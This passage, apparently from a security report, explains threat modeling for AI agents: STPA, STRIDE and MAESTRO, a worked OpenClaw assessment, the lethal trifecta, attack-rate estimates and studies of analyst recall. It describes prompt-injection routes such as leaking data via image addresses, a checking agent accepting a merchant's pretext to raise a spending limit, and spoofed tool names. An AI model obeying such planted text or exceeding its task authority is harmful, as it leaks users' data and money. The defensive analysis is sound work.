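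Most of the paper is about automating threat modeling. Three models that can interpret images propose threats from a diagram of the system, and another model merges their answers. The researchers generated about 1,200 diagrams and descriptions automatically, used two thirds of them for training and divided the rest between validation and testing. They report how the models' error changed during training and show examples in which the models list more threats after training than before.

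Bandara and colleagues describe ASTRIDE as accurate, but they report neither precision, the share of reported threats that are real, nor recall, the share of real threats that the system reports. Error on the validation data was up to three times the error on the training data. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones. Aviv and colleagues considered including ASTRIDE in their comparison but found no public materials that would let them reproduce its analysis.

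### STPA and unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the losses people want to avoid, so analysts don't have to assume an attacker. They define those losses and the hazards that could cause them, then draw a control structure that shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system. Finally, they list the commands that could be unsafe and work out what might lead to each one.

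According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a complete entry for an unsafe control action includes the source of the command, how the command is unsafe, the command itself, the context and the hazard. Here are some examples for the mail assistant's ability to send messages.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends a message it should not send | It emails a colleague the title of the user's medical appointment |
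| It fails to send a message | It moves a meeting and tells nobody |
| It sends a message too early or too late | It announces a new time before the organiser has agreed |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | It notifies three of eight guests, or keeps sending reminders after the meeting |

A stranger's hidden instruction, a misunderstanding, or a programming error could cause the first failure. The analysts look for a safeguard against the action itself, and that safeguard may work whatever the cause.

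*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, update them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues, even though no attacker is involved.

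The researchers first list the people the agent affects and what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss. For example, the user values privacy, so leaking private information is a loss, and guests value prompt notice, so a late update is another. Next, they look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Finally, they turn the requirements into rules that software can check. One rule treats event details as private from anyone who isn't attending. Another requires the agent to email every attendee after each change to an event.

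Software outside the model enforces the rules. It can block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm. A strict rule would forbid the agent to send any email after listing events, but if the agent had to list events to find the conflict, it then couldn't tell the guests about the change. A more flexible rule would hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

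Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a mathematical model, using an analysis tool that searched every possible run up to a set length. The tool quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent, but found no violations when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify people under the rules. These results are preliminary because the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a tool marks a private event as public, the rules won't stop it from leaking. The researchers recommend the approach for agents with a narrow task, since it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

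In STPA, the analyst considers each action in turn instead of every possible sequence, so the work grows in proportion to the number of actions. It is still a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions, which could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios that might lead to a loss. At the same rate, 10 tools with one action each would give 40 unsafe actions and 160 scenarios.

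The difficulty reappears when the analyst has to describe the context. For example, sending an appointment's title is unsafe only if an earlier step read a private event, and the analyst has to think of that combination. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that describing the context depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. A checklist can help, such as the one in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which covers whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper reports that language models were effective at working through these possibilities.

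An STPA control structure can also include people and approval steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to AI tools that carry out safety analyses, and treats the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged model call and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved.

### Whether to extend STRIDE or replace it

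Critics of STRIDE argue that it was designed for systems whose parts have stable roles. Zambare and colleagues say that both STRIDE and PASTA treat a system's architecture as static. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing agents, calls STRIDE insufficient because it often misses risks that arise from an agent's behaviour or cross several layers, and uses MAESTRO instead. But Huang, who proposed MAESTRO, considers STRIDE a good starting point that needs substantial additions, and OWASP describes MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE, so the two sides disagree less than the argument over replacing STRIDE suggests.

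Others keep the six categories and interpret them more broadly. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. The Cloud Security Alliance has also published a version, STRIDE+LM, that adds "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding". Prompt injection may therefore count as spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege or an agent-specific attack, depending on the author, but the label matters much less than whether the team considers the attack at all.

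*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps the four questions and offers a separate checklist, similar to STRIDE, for the parts of a system that use language models. The Shostack + Friends Blog explains that, in work with clients, engineers found that existing catalogues of AI threats took a long time to learn, repeated ordinary security problems and produced findings they could not act on. This evidence comes from Shostack's own practice and supports Shostack's own checklist, but it points to a real drawback of adding ever more categories.

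The comparison by Aviv and colleagues also casts doubt on whether missing categories are the main problem. STRIDE-GPT matched eight of the nine threats that involved impersonating someone with authority, but only three of the seven that involved poor records or hidden responsibility. Repudiation has always been one of STRIDE's six categories, so the tool missed the other four despite having a category for them. The numbers are small, and a human analyst might have done better.

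A stronger criticism of STRIDE is that teams apply it to one component at a time, a weakness Microsoft had acknowledged. Christian Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* describes an attack in which hostile text affects what the agent retrieves, the retrieved material changes its plan, and the new plan leads to a tool call that leaks data. A STRIDE review of each component finds nothing wrong, but a team can find the problem by applying the same six categories to the whole path. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* argues that STRIDE still works for AI, but that AI undermines the assumption that each part has a fixed role, since an agent can act as a user, a service and a channel for data all at once. Bishop Fox expects teams to use STRIDE and MAESTRO together.

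The sensible first step for a team that already knows STRIDE is to apply it to paths from untrusted text to powerful tools, using a short list of agent threats to guide the search. Replacing the whole method would take more work, and there is little evidence that a replacement finds more threats.

### Planning for a model that follows the wrong instructions

A team using any of these methods should assume that the model may follow an attacker's instructions, so the team can't rely on it to enforce important rules. The specification for the Agent Payments Protocol treats every agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, and Bishop Fox recommends treating agents as potential insider threats.

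Aviv and colleagues show why with a purchase on a test version of the payments system. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to check the proposed purchase against the user's request, but a recent change to its written instructions lets it accept a higher amount if the circumstances seem to justify one. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need a limit of $80, and the merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80. The checking agent accepts this explanation and raises no warning. The user approves the higher limit, which is described as headroom for the checkout. The merchant then charges $80, and all the digital signatures are valid.

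The proposed fix has ordinary code, not the model, compare the amount with the user's limit, and the approval screen shows the exact maximum. The merchant's text can include a price, but it is not a valid reason to raise the limit. Similarly, the program that runs the mail assistant's loop could check each recipient before sending a message, regardless of the model's stated reason for sending it.

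Limiting the agent's access also helps if the team chooses the right limit. OWASP describes the danger of a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. One remedy is to give the agent no more access than the user has, but a hostile email could still get a mail assistant to do anything the user can do. The team should grant only the access the current task needs, so that an assistant summarising the inbox can't send anything.

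The team also has to look for harm that can occur without an attacker, as in the calendar example. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, who argued that harmful behaviour, such as unsafe recommendations and discriminatory outcomes, should count as a breach. They called for threat models and an analysis of causes and effects, including how one agent's failure could set off failures in others, before anyone signs off on an agent. A simple way to begin is to ask, for each tool, what would happen if the agent used it at the wrong time, on the wrong data or not at all.

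### When to reopen the review

A review describes the agent as it was on one day. Jenkins and colleagues list updates, reconfiguration and new tool connections as changes that could affect an agent's approval. They leave open what evidence should justify a new certification and who should be able to suspend the old one. Aviv and colleagues recommend versioning instructions, approval thresholds and tool permissions as parts of the product, and recording every change. The camera purchase went wrong partly because someone had changed only the instructions, which a team might not consider a software change.

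| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool | Which private data could reach it, and where the data it reads could go |
| A wider permission | What a hostile message could now make the agent do |
| A new memory store | Who can write to it, and how long a planted instruction would last |
| A new underlying model | Resistance to attacks and ordinary mistakes, because the earlier tests describe the old model |
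| New instructions or thresholds | Whether any safeguard depended on the old ones |

The team does not need to repeat the whole analysis each time the agent changes. Adding an eleventh tool to an agent that makes five calls creates 61,051 new sequences, but if four of the existing tools read private data and the new one sends data out, the team has only four new pairs to examine. It is harder to limit the analysis after a change of model, because the diagram stays the same but the agent's behaviour may change everywhere.

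Some teams automate part of threat modeling. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that examines an agent's code and applies MAESTRO as part of the software's build and release process, so that the threat model doesn't go out of date.

Changes can also come from outside the team. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate another attack, in which several companies share a set of tools and a merchant adds one whose name closely resembles that of a rival's price-quoting tool. Some of the shopping agent's requests then go to the wrong company. The agent's code has not changed, so a check that runs only when the team releases software would miss the attack. The researchers recommend tying each tool to the one server allowed to provide it and rejecting tools that share a name. A team that uses another company's model has a similar problem,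 and needs either to stay on a fixed version or to arrange for notice before the supplier changes the model.

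## A worked threat model of a personal assistant agent

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. A single language model can run commands, browse the web, read and change files, send messages and store long-term memories. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenClaw to demonstrate a method that starts from the harm to a business and works back to possible attacks.

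In the threat model's hypothetical scenario, a developer runs an online booking platform alone. The developer gives the assistant, OpenClaw, instructions through the messaging app Telegram and lets it read and answer customers' support emails. It also has full access to the platform's live database, which the website and payment system depend on. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the commands can reach, but the sandbox is off by default.

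### The OpenClaw assessment

The researchers drew a data flow diagram and identified seven assets. For each one, they asked how badly the business would suffer if someone exposed it, altered it or made it unavailable. This produced nine scenarios, and they rated the impact of eight as High.

| Asset | What could happen | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys for outside services | Someone steals them | High |
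| Messaging accounts | The assistant sends unauthorised messages | High |
| Workspace files | Source code or passwords leak | High |
| Conversation history and memory | Someone plants false memories | Moderate |
| The assistant itself | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
| Customer database | Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | High |
| | Someone steals customers' records | High |
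| | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| The platform's customers | The assistant sends them phishing messages | High |

They then considered four sources of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. For each scenario they built an attack tree with two objectives, both of which must be met. To steal customers' records, for example, an attacker has to make the model follow hostile instructions and then get the data out.

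The analysts rate the likelihood of each route to an objective as Low, Moderate or High. For an attacker, this rating combines how well the attacker's skill matches the attack with how likely the attack is to get past existing protections. Each objective takes the highest rating among its routes, and the overall likelihood is the lower of the two objectives' ratings. The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact, with Low counted as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

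| Scenario | Source of harm | Controls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer records | Malicious customer | Default settings | 9 |
| | | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| | | Sandbox, approved email recipients and cleaned-up output | 3 |
| Outage from heavy queries | Competitor | Default settings | 9 |
| | | Limits on queries and connections | 3 |
| Corrupted records | Accident | Default settings | 6 |
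| | | Read-only database account | 3 |

The sandbox leaves the first score at 9 because it blocks only one of several ways data can leak. It stops commands from uploading data, but the email tool runs outside it. Telegram also loads images automatically, so the assistant can leak records by putting them in an image's web address. To bring the score down to 3, the developer also has to restrict who can receive email and remove such addresses from the assistant's replies. The rating for hostile instructions stays High throughout because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job.

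The assistant can corrupt the records without an attacker. The developer asks it to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and it writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid". The command cancels every old booking, and the payment system tries to refund customers who had already received the service. A read-only account prevents this but also stops the assistant from cancelling any bookings. The researchers mention an alternative that keeps the feature, in which a person confirms each change before the database saves it.

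All the ratings are expert judgments. Van hamme and colleagues did not attack a running assistant or count how often it wrote a faulty command. Their finding about the sandbox is firmer than the scores because it depends on where OpenClaw runs each tool, which anyone can check. The scores also look more precise than they are. A scenario with High impact scores at least 3 whatever the controls, so a fall from 9 to 3 means the likelihood rating went from High to Low, not that two thirds of the risk has gone.

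Small choices can also change the results. The researchers rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate impact, but their method gives each scenario the highest impact rating from any source, so the corrupted records count as High. If the accident kept its Moderate rating, the score would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3. The reduction for stolen records depends on the list of approved recipients. If the assistant can answer any customer, it can send the records to the malicious one.

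### Sorting an assistant's tools

A team can find many of the same problems by sorting an agent's tools. The example here is a hypothetical assistant that can read mail, browse the web, read files, run code, send mail and edit the calendar. All figures for it are illustrative.

| Tool | Brings in outside text | Exposes private data | Acts on the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | ✓ | ✓ | |
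| Browse | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Read files | | ✓ | |
| Run code | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Send mail | | | ✓ |
| Edit calendar | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Some of these entries depend on the design. Browsing counts as acting on the outside world because a web address can carry data out, as in the Superhuman leak. It exposes no private data here because the browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts. The file tool opens only documents the user wrote, but it would also take in outside text if it could open downloaded attachments. Code can download a page, open a file and upload that file elsewhere. The calendar contains private events and invitations from strangers, and changing an event can send a message to its guests.

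In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which together let a prompt injection steal data. In the example, running code and editing the calendar each provide all three. The other four tools form six pairs, and three of those pairs complete the trifecta:

- read mail and send mail
- read mail and browse
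- browse and read files

Removing the send-mail tool would therefore break up only one of the three pairs and leave the calendar and code tools untouched.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do no more than two of these three things in a single session: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, with human approval or another reliable check.

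Meta uses a mail assistant as its main example and gives three ways to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The second option makes sense for a test system but not for an assistant meant to handle private mail. An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

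The Rule of Two covers some attacks that the trifecta does not. If a hostile invitation causes the assistant to delete next week's meetings, no data leaks, but the attacker still does harm. Willison welcomed this addition but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", since an agent that reads outside text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and its security researcher Mick Ayzenberg explained that an agent without the second property should be unable to change any system that matters. A team using the rule therefore has to decide which systems matter, and for most users the calendar would be one of them.

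Meta also says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, such as OpenClaw's wrongly cancelled bookings.

### Estimating how often an attack would succeed

Suppose the assistant's users together receive one million messages a month, one message in 100,000 is hostile, and 2% of hostile messages succeed. That gives 10 attempts a month and the following number of expected successes:

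1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.02 = 0.2 a month

On average, one attack would succeed every five months. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, over five months and to about 91% over a year.

If 1,000 users are equally exposed, each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a successful attack each month, but the company should expect two or three successful attacks a year.

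The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

| Input changed | New value | Expected successes a month | Chance of at least one in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.2 | 18% |
| Messages a month | 10 million | 2 | 87% |
| | 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Hostile share | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 87% |
| | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 | 2% |
| Success rate | 20% | 2 | 89% |
| | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2% |

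A tenfold change in any input changes the expected number of successes tenfold. The true figure is 200 successes a month if all three inputs are ten times too low, and 0.0002 a month, or about one every 400 years, if all three are ten times too high.

The company can count the messages and estimate the success rate by testing, although results vary widely. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), between 0% and about 19% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and its safeguards. The hostile share is the hardest input to estimate before launch because it depends on attackers, and it could rise quickly if someone published an attack that worked.

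Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose all 10 hostile messages in a month are copies of one another, with a 2% chance that they all work and a 98% chance that none do. The expected number of successes is still 0.2, and the chance of at least one falls from 18% to 2%. But a month with any successes now has 10, whereas independent attempts would usually produce only one.

### Comparing three changes to the design

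The team could stop the assistant from sending anything out after it reads outside text, ask the user to approve each outgoing action, or give the assistant access to fewer files. The table shows the estimated number of successful attacks a month that could still steal mail or files under each change.

| Change | Attacks that can steal mail | Attacks that can steal files | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
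| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| No outbound sending after outside text | About 0 | About 0 | The assistant can't answer a message it has just read |
| Human approval | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10,000 approvals a month |
| Narrower file access | 0.2 | 0.02 | Some requests fail or need extra permission |

The first change works because ordinary code can enforce it, however persuasive the hostile message is. The estimate of about zero holds only if the team closes every route in the example (email, web requests, network access from code and calendar invitations), because overlooking one can undo the benefit. An entry in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval if it went only to the user's own inbox. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker.

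OpenAI offers a similar restriction as an option in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. Connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features still pose some risk, and hostile text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the setting as unnecessary for most users.

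A complete block would remove one of a mail assistant's main uses. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) measured this kind of loss of usefulness in simulated office tasks. The system it describes tracks whether an agent has read untrusted text, blocks unsafe actions, and suggests safe ways to continue. With one model, the full system completed 88% of the tasks, compared with only 35% when the suggestions were removed. No attack succeeded in either case. The system's developers ran the tests themselves on only 20 task designs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other products, but the gap suggests that much of the lost usefulness comes from blocking an agent without giving it another way to finish.

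One of those ways is to have a temporary copy of the agent read the untrusted text. The copy can return only answers in a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. A mail assistant could use a copy to read a meeting request and return the proposed date and time. The main assistant could then reply without ever seeing the sender's words. A hostile message could produce the wrong date, but it could not give the main assistant new instructions. Without such copies, Kravchenko and colleagues' system completed 56.5% of the tasks.

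Splitting the work among several permanent agents helps less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated groups of agents in which any agent that received sensitive data stayed restricted afterwards. Using more agents, or giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, kept more of the work unrestricted. But adding agents could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor, and no arrangement completely stopped the restrictions from spreading.

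Human approval stops few attacks in the example because people tend to approve what they are shown. Anthropic placed one dangerous command among the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers who were using its coding tool, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If users of the mail assistant also caught 13.6% of attacks, expected successes would fall from 0.2 to 0.17 a month. If the assistant sent one message for every 100 it read, users would have to approve 10,000 messages a month, or about 370,000 for each attack they stopped.

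The study may understate what people would notice in their own mail, because the testers were not working on their own projects and an unfamiliar recipient may be easier to spot than a dangerous command. Anthropic was also comparing people with an automatic checker that it was about to make the default. That checker blocked 89% of the same commands, which would reduce expected successes to 0.022 if it did equally well against hostile email. Approval probably works best when requests are rare. Users of the coding tool rejected 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to perform a single action.

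Narrower file access limits what a successful attack can steal, but it doesn't stop attacks. The estimate of 0.02 assumes that one task in ten needs files, that the assistant has file access only during those tasks, and that attacks arrive at random. All 0.2 attacks could still steal mail. The team would also have to apply the same limits to the code tool, or the assistant could use code to open files that the file tool blocks.

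Existing credentials often give much broader access than a task needs. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a common type of GitHub access token lets a coding assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes calculating permissions from the written task when the agent receives it.

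Deciding what access each task needs is the hard part. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader access than the user intended. The mail assistant's program should therefore set file permissions based on the user's request before the model reads any outside text. The same paper recommends judging such limits by how many attacks they prevent, how often they block legitimate requests, and how much work they create for users.

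A reasonable design would combine the first and third changes. After reading outside text, the assistant could send messages only to the user's existing contacts or to an address the user types in. An approval button for new recipients would be a poor substitute, because the attacker could supply the address and most users might approve it. The assistant also could not count everyone who had written to the user as a contact, since that would include the attacker.

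This design leaves some risk from contacts whose accounts an attacker has taken over. If one hostile message in 20 came from such an account, and the other safeguards worked, about 0.01 attacks a month would succeed, or one every eight years.

### The record of the review

The team should record its decisions on one page that a new engineer could understand without having attended the review. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorised to take, so the record should also state whom the assistant acts for and what it may do. It should label any guesses so the team knows which figures to replace when it has better evidence.

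The conditions for reopening the review should be specific enough that someone can tell when they have been met. An attack tree helps because, as Van hamme and colleagues point out, it lets the team see which objectives and scenarios a new attack technique affects without repeating the whole assessment. The page for the example might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product reviewed | Mail assistant with six tools; versions of the model, instructions and permissions; date |
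| Authority | Acts only for the logged-in user, and only on tasks the user has requested |
| Assumptions about use | One million messages a month (counted in a trial); 1 in 100,000 hostile (guess); 2% of attacks succeed (guess until tested); 1 hostile message in 20 comes from a contact (guess) |
| Assumptions about the system | The browser is logged out; the file tool can't open downloads; code has the same file limits as the file tool |
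| Required controls | After outside text: mail and invitations go only to contacts or addresses the user types; no live web requests; no network access for code. File access covers one folder and ends with the task |
| Accepted risks | About 0.01 thefts a month through contacts' accounts; hostile text may make a summary wrong; the assistant may make a mistake while editing the calendar |
| Owner | A named product manager accepts the risks; a named engineer maintains and tests the controls |
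| Reopen if | The team changes the model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory; more than 2% of test attacks succeed; the company finds more than 100 hostile messages in a month; someone finds a new way to send data out; any private data leaks |
| Next review | Six months after launch, even if none of these things has happened |

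## Experiments that measure how many threats analysts find

The record of a review shows which threats a team found, but not how many it missed. To estimate that, researchers give several teams the same design and compare their lists with an answer key. They usually report precision and sometimes recall. If a team reviewing the mail assistant lists 10 threats, 8 of them real, and the answer key contains 20 threats, its precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and its recall is 8/20, or 0.4.

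### The Leuven study

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE at KU Leuven in Belgium, in what they describe as the first study to measure how much effort it takes and how effective it is. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. They received about 50 pages of documentation, three lectures and a supervised four-hour lab, then had about ten days to finish at home. The students had more training than practitioners at Microsoft, who typically had no more than two hours.

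The main part of the study covers the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams analysed a version of the system with no security controls. Two of the researchers built the answer key from Microsoft's threat trees by keeping every branch that applied to the system. A reported threat counted as correct if it matched one of those branches, fitted the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. The two researchers marked the lists separately and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. Teams had to give only one example of each kind of threat, so a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to repeat it for the others. Without this rule, the average team would have had 214 threats to list.

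The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, though it also reported the most incorrect threats (15). The weakest found 8 and missed 52. The best team raises the average considerably, and median recall was about 0.26.

Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or 0.9 including the time they spent writing them up. Teams that worked longer did not find more. A study of ten teams could easily miss a modest benefit from extra time, but the result gives little support to the idea that a longer meeting would fix low recall.

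At least one team found each threat. The researchers had the impression that the number of branches overwhelmed the students, especially for denial of service, which had 20. Students overlooked almost three denial of service threats for every one they identified correctly. For repudiation, they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, often because their descriptions were too vague to assess.

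The students rated each step of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty. The researchers' impression from the questionnaires and final exams was that the students did not realise how much they had missed, but nobody asked the students to estimate their own recall. Teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them, with a correlation of 0.81. A team that judges its work by how smoothly the session went may therefore misjudge it.

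In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the design before analysing it. Their diagrams had 47 elements on average, up from 14, and they spent 74 hours on the task, up from 25. They found 0.5 correct threats an hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31. Only one researcher marked their work, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions, but recall was still low when the design included security controls.

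### Comparing one method with another

In 2018, Tuma and Scandariato had 110 students compare STRIDE per element with STRIDE per interaction. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 students, who worked almost entirely in pairs. Each pair had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system.

| | Per element | Per interaction |
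|---|---|---|
| **Original experiment** | | |
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Replication** | | |
| Correct threats per team | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in the original experiment and the per-interaction teams did slightly better in the replication, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The only significant difference between the variants in the original experiment was in recall, which the replication did not measure.

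These results don't show that the two variants work equally well. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were within 0.5 threats an hour and five percentage points of precision of each other, but could not establish that either because the teams differed too much. One pair found almost 11 correct threats an hour, while two pairs found none. Another pair reported 63 incorrect threats, partly because the researchers marked a threat as incorrect if it lacked a description or an assumption. That rule accounts for some of the low precision.

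Tuma and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE among professionals at two companies. Participants at a truck manufacturer had experience with threat analysis, while those at a company that develops and tests autonomous driving systems had none. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

| | Truck manufacturer: STRIDE | Truck manufacturer: eSTRIDE | Driving company: STRIDE | Driving company: eSTRIDE |
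|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Incorrect threats | 15 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE teams, and found threats overall at about the same rate. They did not find the high-priority threats sooner, because they first had to add assets and priorities to their diagrams. At the truck manufacturer, the eSTRIDE team found all four of the high-priority threats on the STRIDE team's list. At the driving company, it missed two of the six.

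With only one team per method at each company, a more capable team could account for the difference. The researchers, some of whom had invented eSTRIDE, also judged the priorities themselves, though they checked the unclear cases with the companies. The same pattern at two companies makes chance a less likely explanation, so the doubling is promising, but other teams can't assume they would see the same gain.

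A comparison of methods designed for AI products was less encouraging. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three such methods to a small company's system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant to this system.

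One method covered three of the nine risks and missed prompt injection, although the system reads emails from outside the company. The other two covered four each. None of the three identified excessive agency (giving a model more power or independence than it needs) or threats from the outside models and software the system depends on. The researchers counted only clear matches and studied one system, so other analysts might score the methods higher. Still, a team could choose a method designed for AI and not be led to consider excessive agency, which is one of the main concerns with an agentic product.

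Seven of the company's developers read a written report of the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". On average, they rated ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with software support, highest on every measure, but they had not used the methods themselves.

### Students as stand-ins for professionals

Most of these experiments used students, who are easier to recruit in large numbers and can all work on the same system. Scandariato and colleagues cite research in which students did about as well as professionals at some related tasks, such as selecting requirements. The published rates make the professionals look much faster, but the Leuven researchers counted person-hours, while the other two studies counted hours for the whole team. Dividing those two studies' rates by team size makes the figures more comparable.

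| Analysts | Correct threats per person-hour, including write-up |
|---|---|
| Leuven students, first two years | 0.9 |
| Student pairs, STRIDE per element | 1.3 |
| Student pairs, STRIDE per interaction | 1.8 |
| Truck manufacturer, STRIDE | 1.0 |
| Truck manufacturer, eSTRIDE | 0.6 |
| Driving company, STRIDE | 1.9 |
| Driving company, eSTRIDE | 1.9 |

The experiments used different systems and marking rules, so the order of the rows means little. But students and professionals both found roughly one or two correct threats per person-hour, which suggests that the student experiments are a reasonable guide to how much work threat modeling takes.

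Experiments with students may be a worse guide to how well professionals judge a threat's priority than to how many threats they find. At the truck manufacturer, the STRIDE team's priority ratings matched the researchers' for 73% of threats. At the driving company, where the participants were new to threat analysis, only 32% matched, and the researchers lowered half of the team's ratings. Inexperienced analysts can apparently list many real threats without knowing which to fix first. Professionals also know their own product's history, which students can't learn from 50 pages of documentation. On the other hand, the Leuven students had ten days and were graded on their work, while a product team close to launch may give the task much less attention.

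*Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) is a plan to compare students' results by gender, nationality and field of study, and reports no findings. Each participant would work alone on the same diagram and estimate their own precision and recall. This would measure overconfidence, which the Leuven researchers could only infer. Tuma and Mbaka expected men and women to perform equally well, but women to rate their own work lower.

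### Marking without a complete answer key

A recall figure is only as reliable as the answer key. The Leuven key came from the threat trees, so a team that found a real attack outside them would have had it marked incorrect. This matters more for an agent, because the trees predate prompt injection. The key also gave every threat equal weight, so a team with a recall of 0.36 may have found most of the serious threats or very few of them.

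Comparing two independent lists gives some idea of what each team missed, even without a key. At the truck manufacturer, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with only 6 in common, so together they found 19. At the driving company, they found 40 and 32, with 14 in common, for a total of 58. In both cases, merging the lists gave about 45% more correct threats than the longer list.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of threats, by a method ecologists use to count animals. The STRIDE team at the truck manufacturer found 6 of the 13 threats on the other team's list, or 46%. If the 12 threats it found were also 46% of all the threats, the total was 12 ÷ 0.46, or about 26, and the two teams together found 73% of them. The same calculation for the driving company gives about 91 threats, of which the teams found 44% and 35% separately and 63% together.

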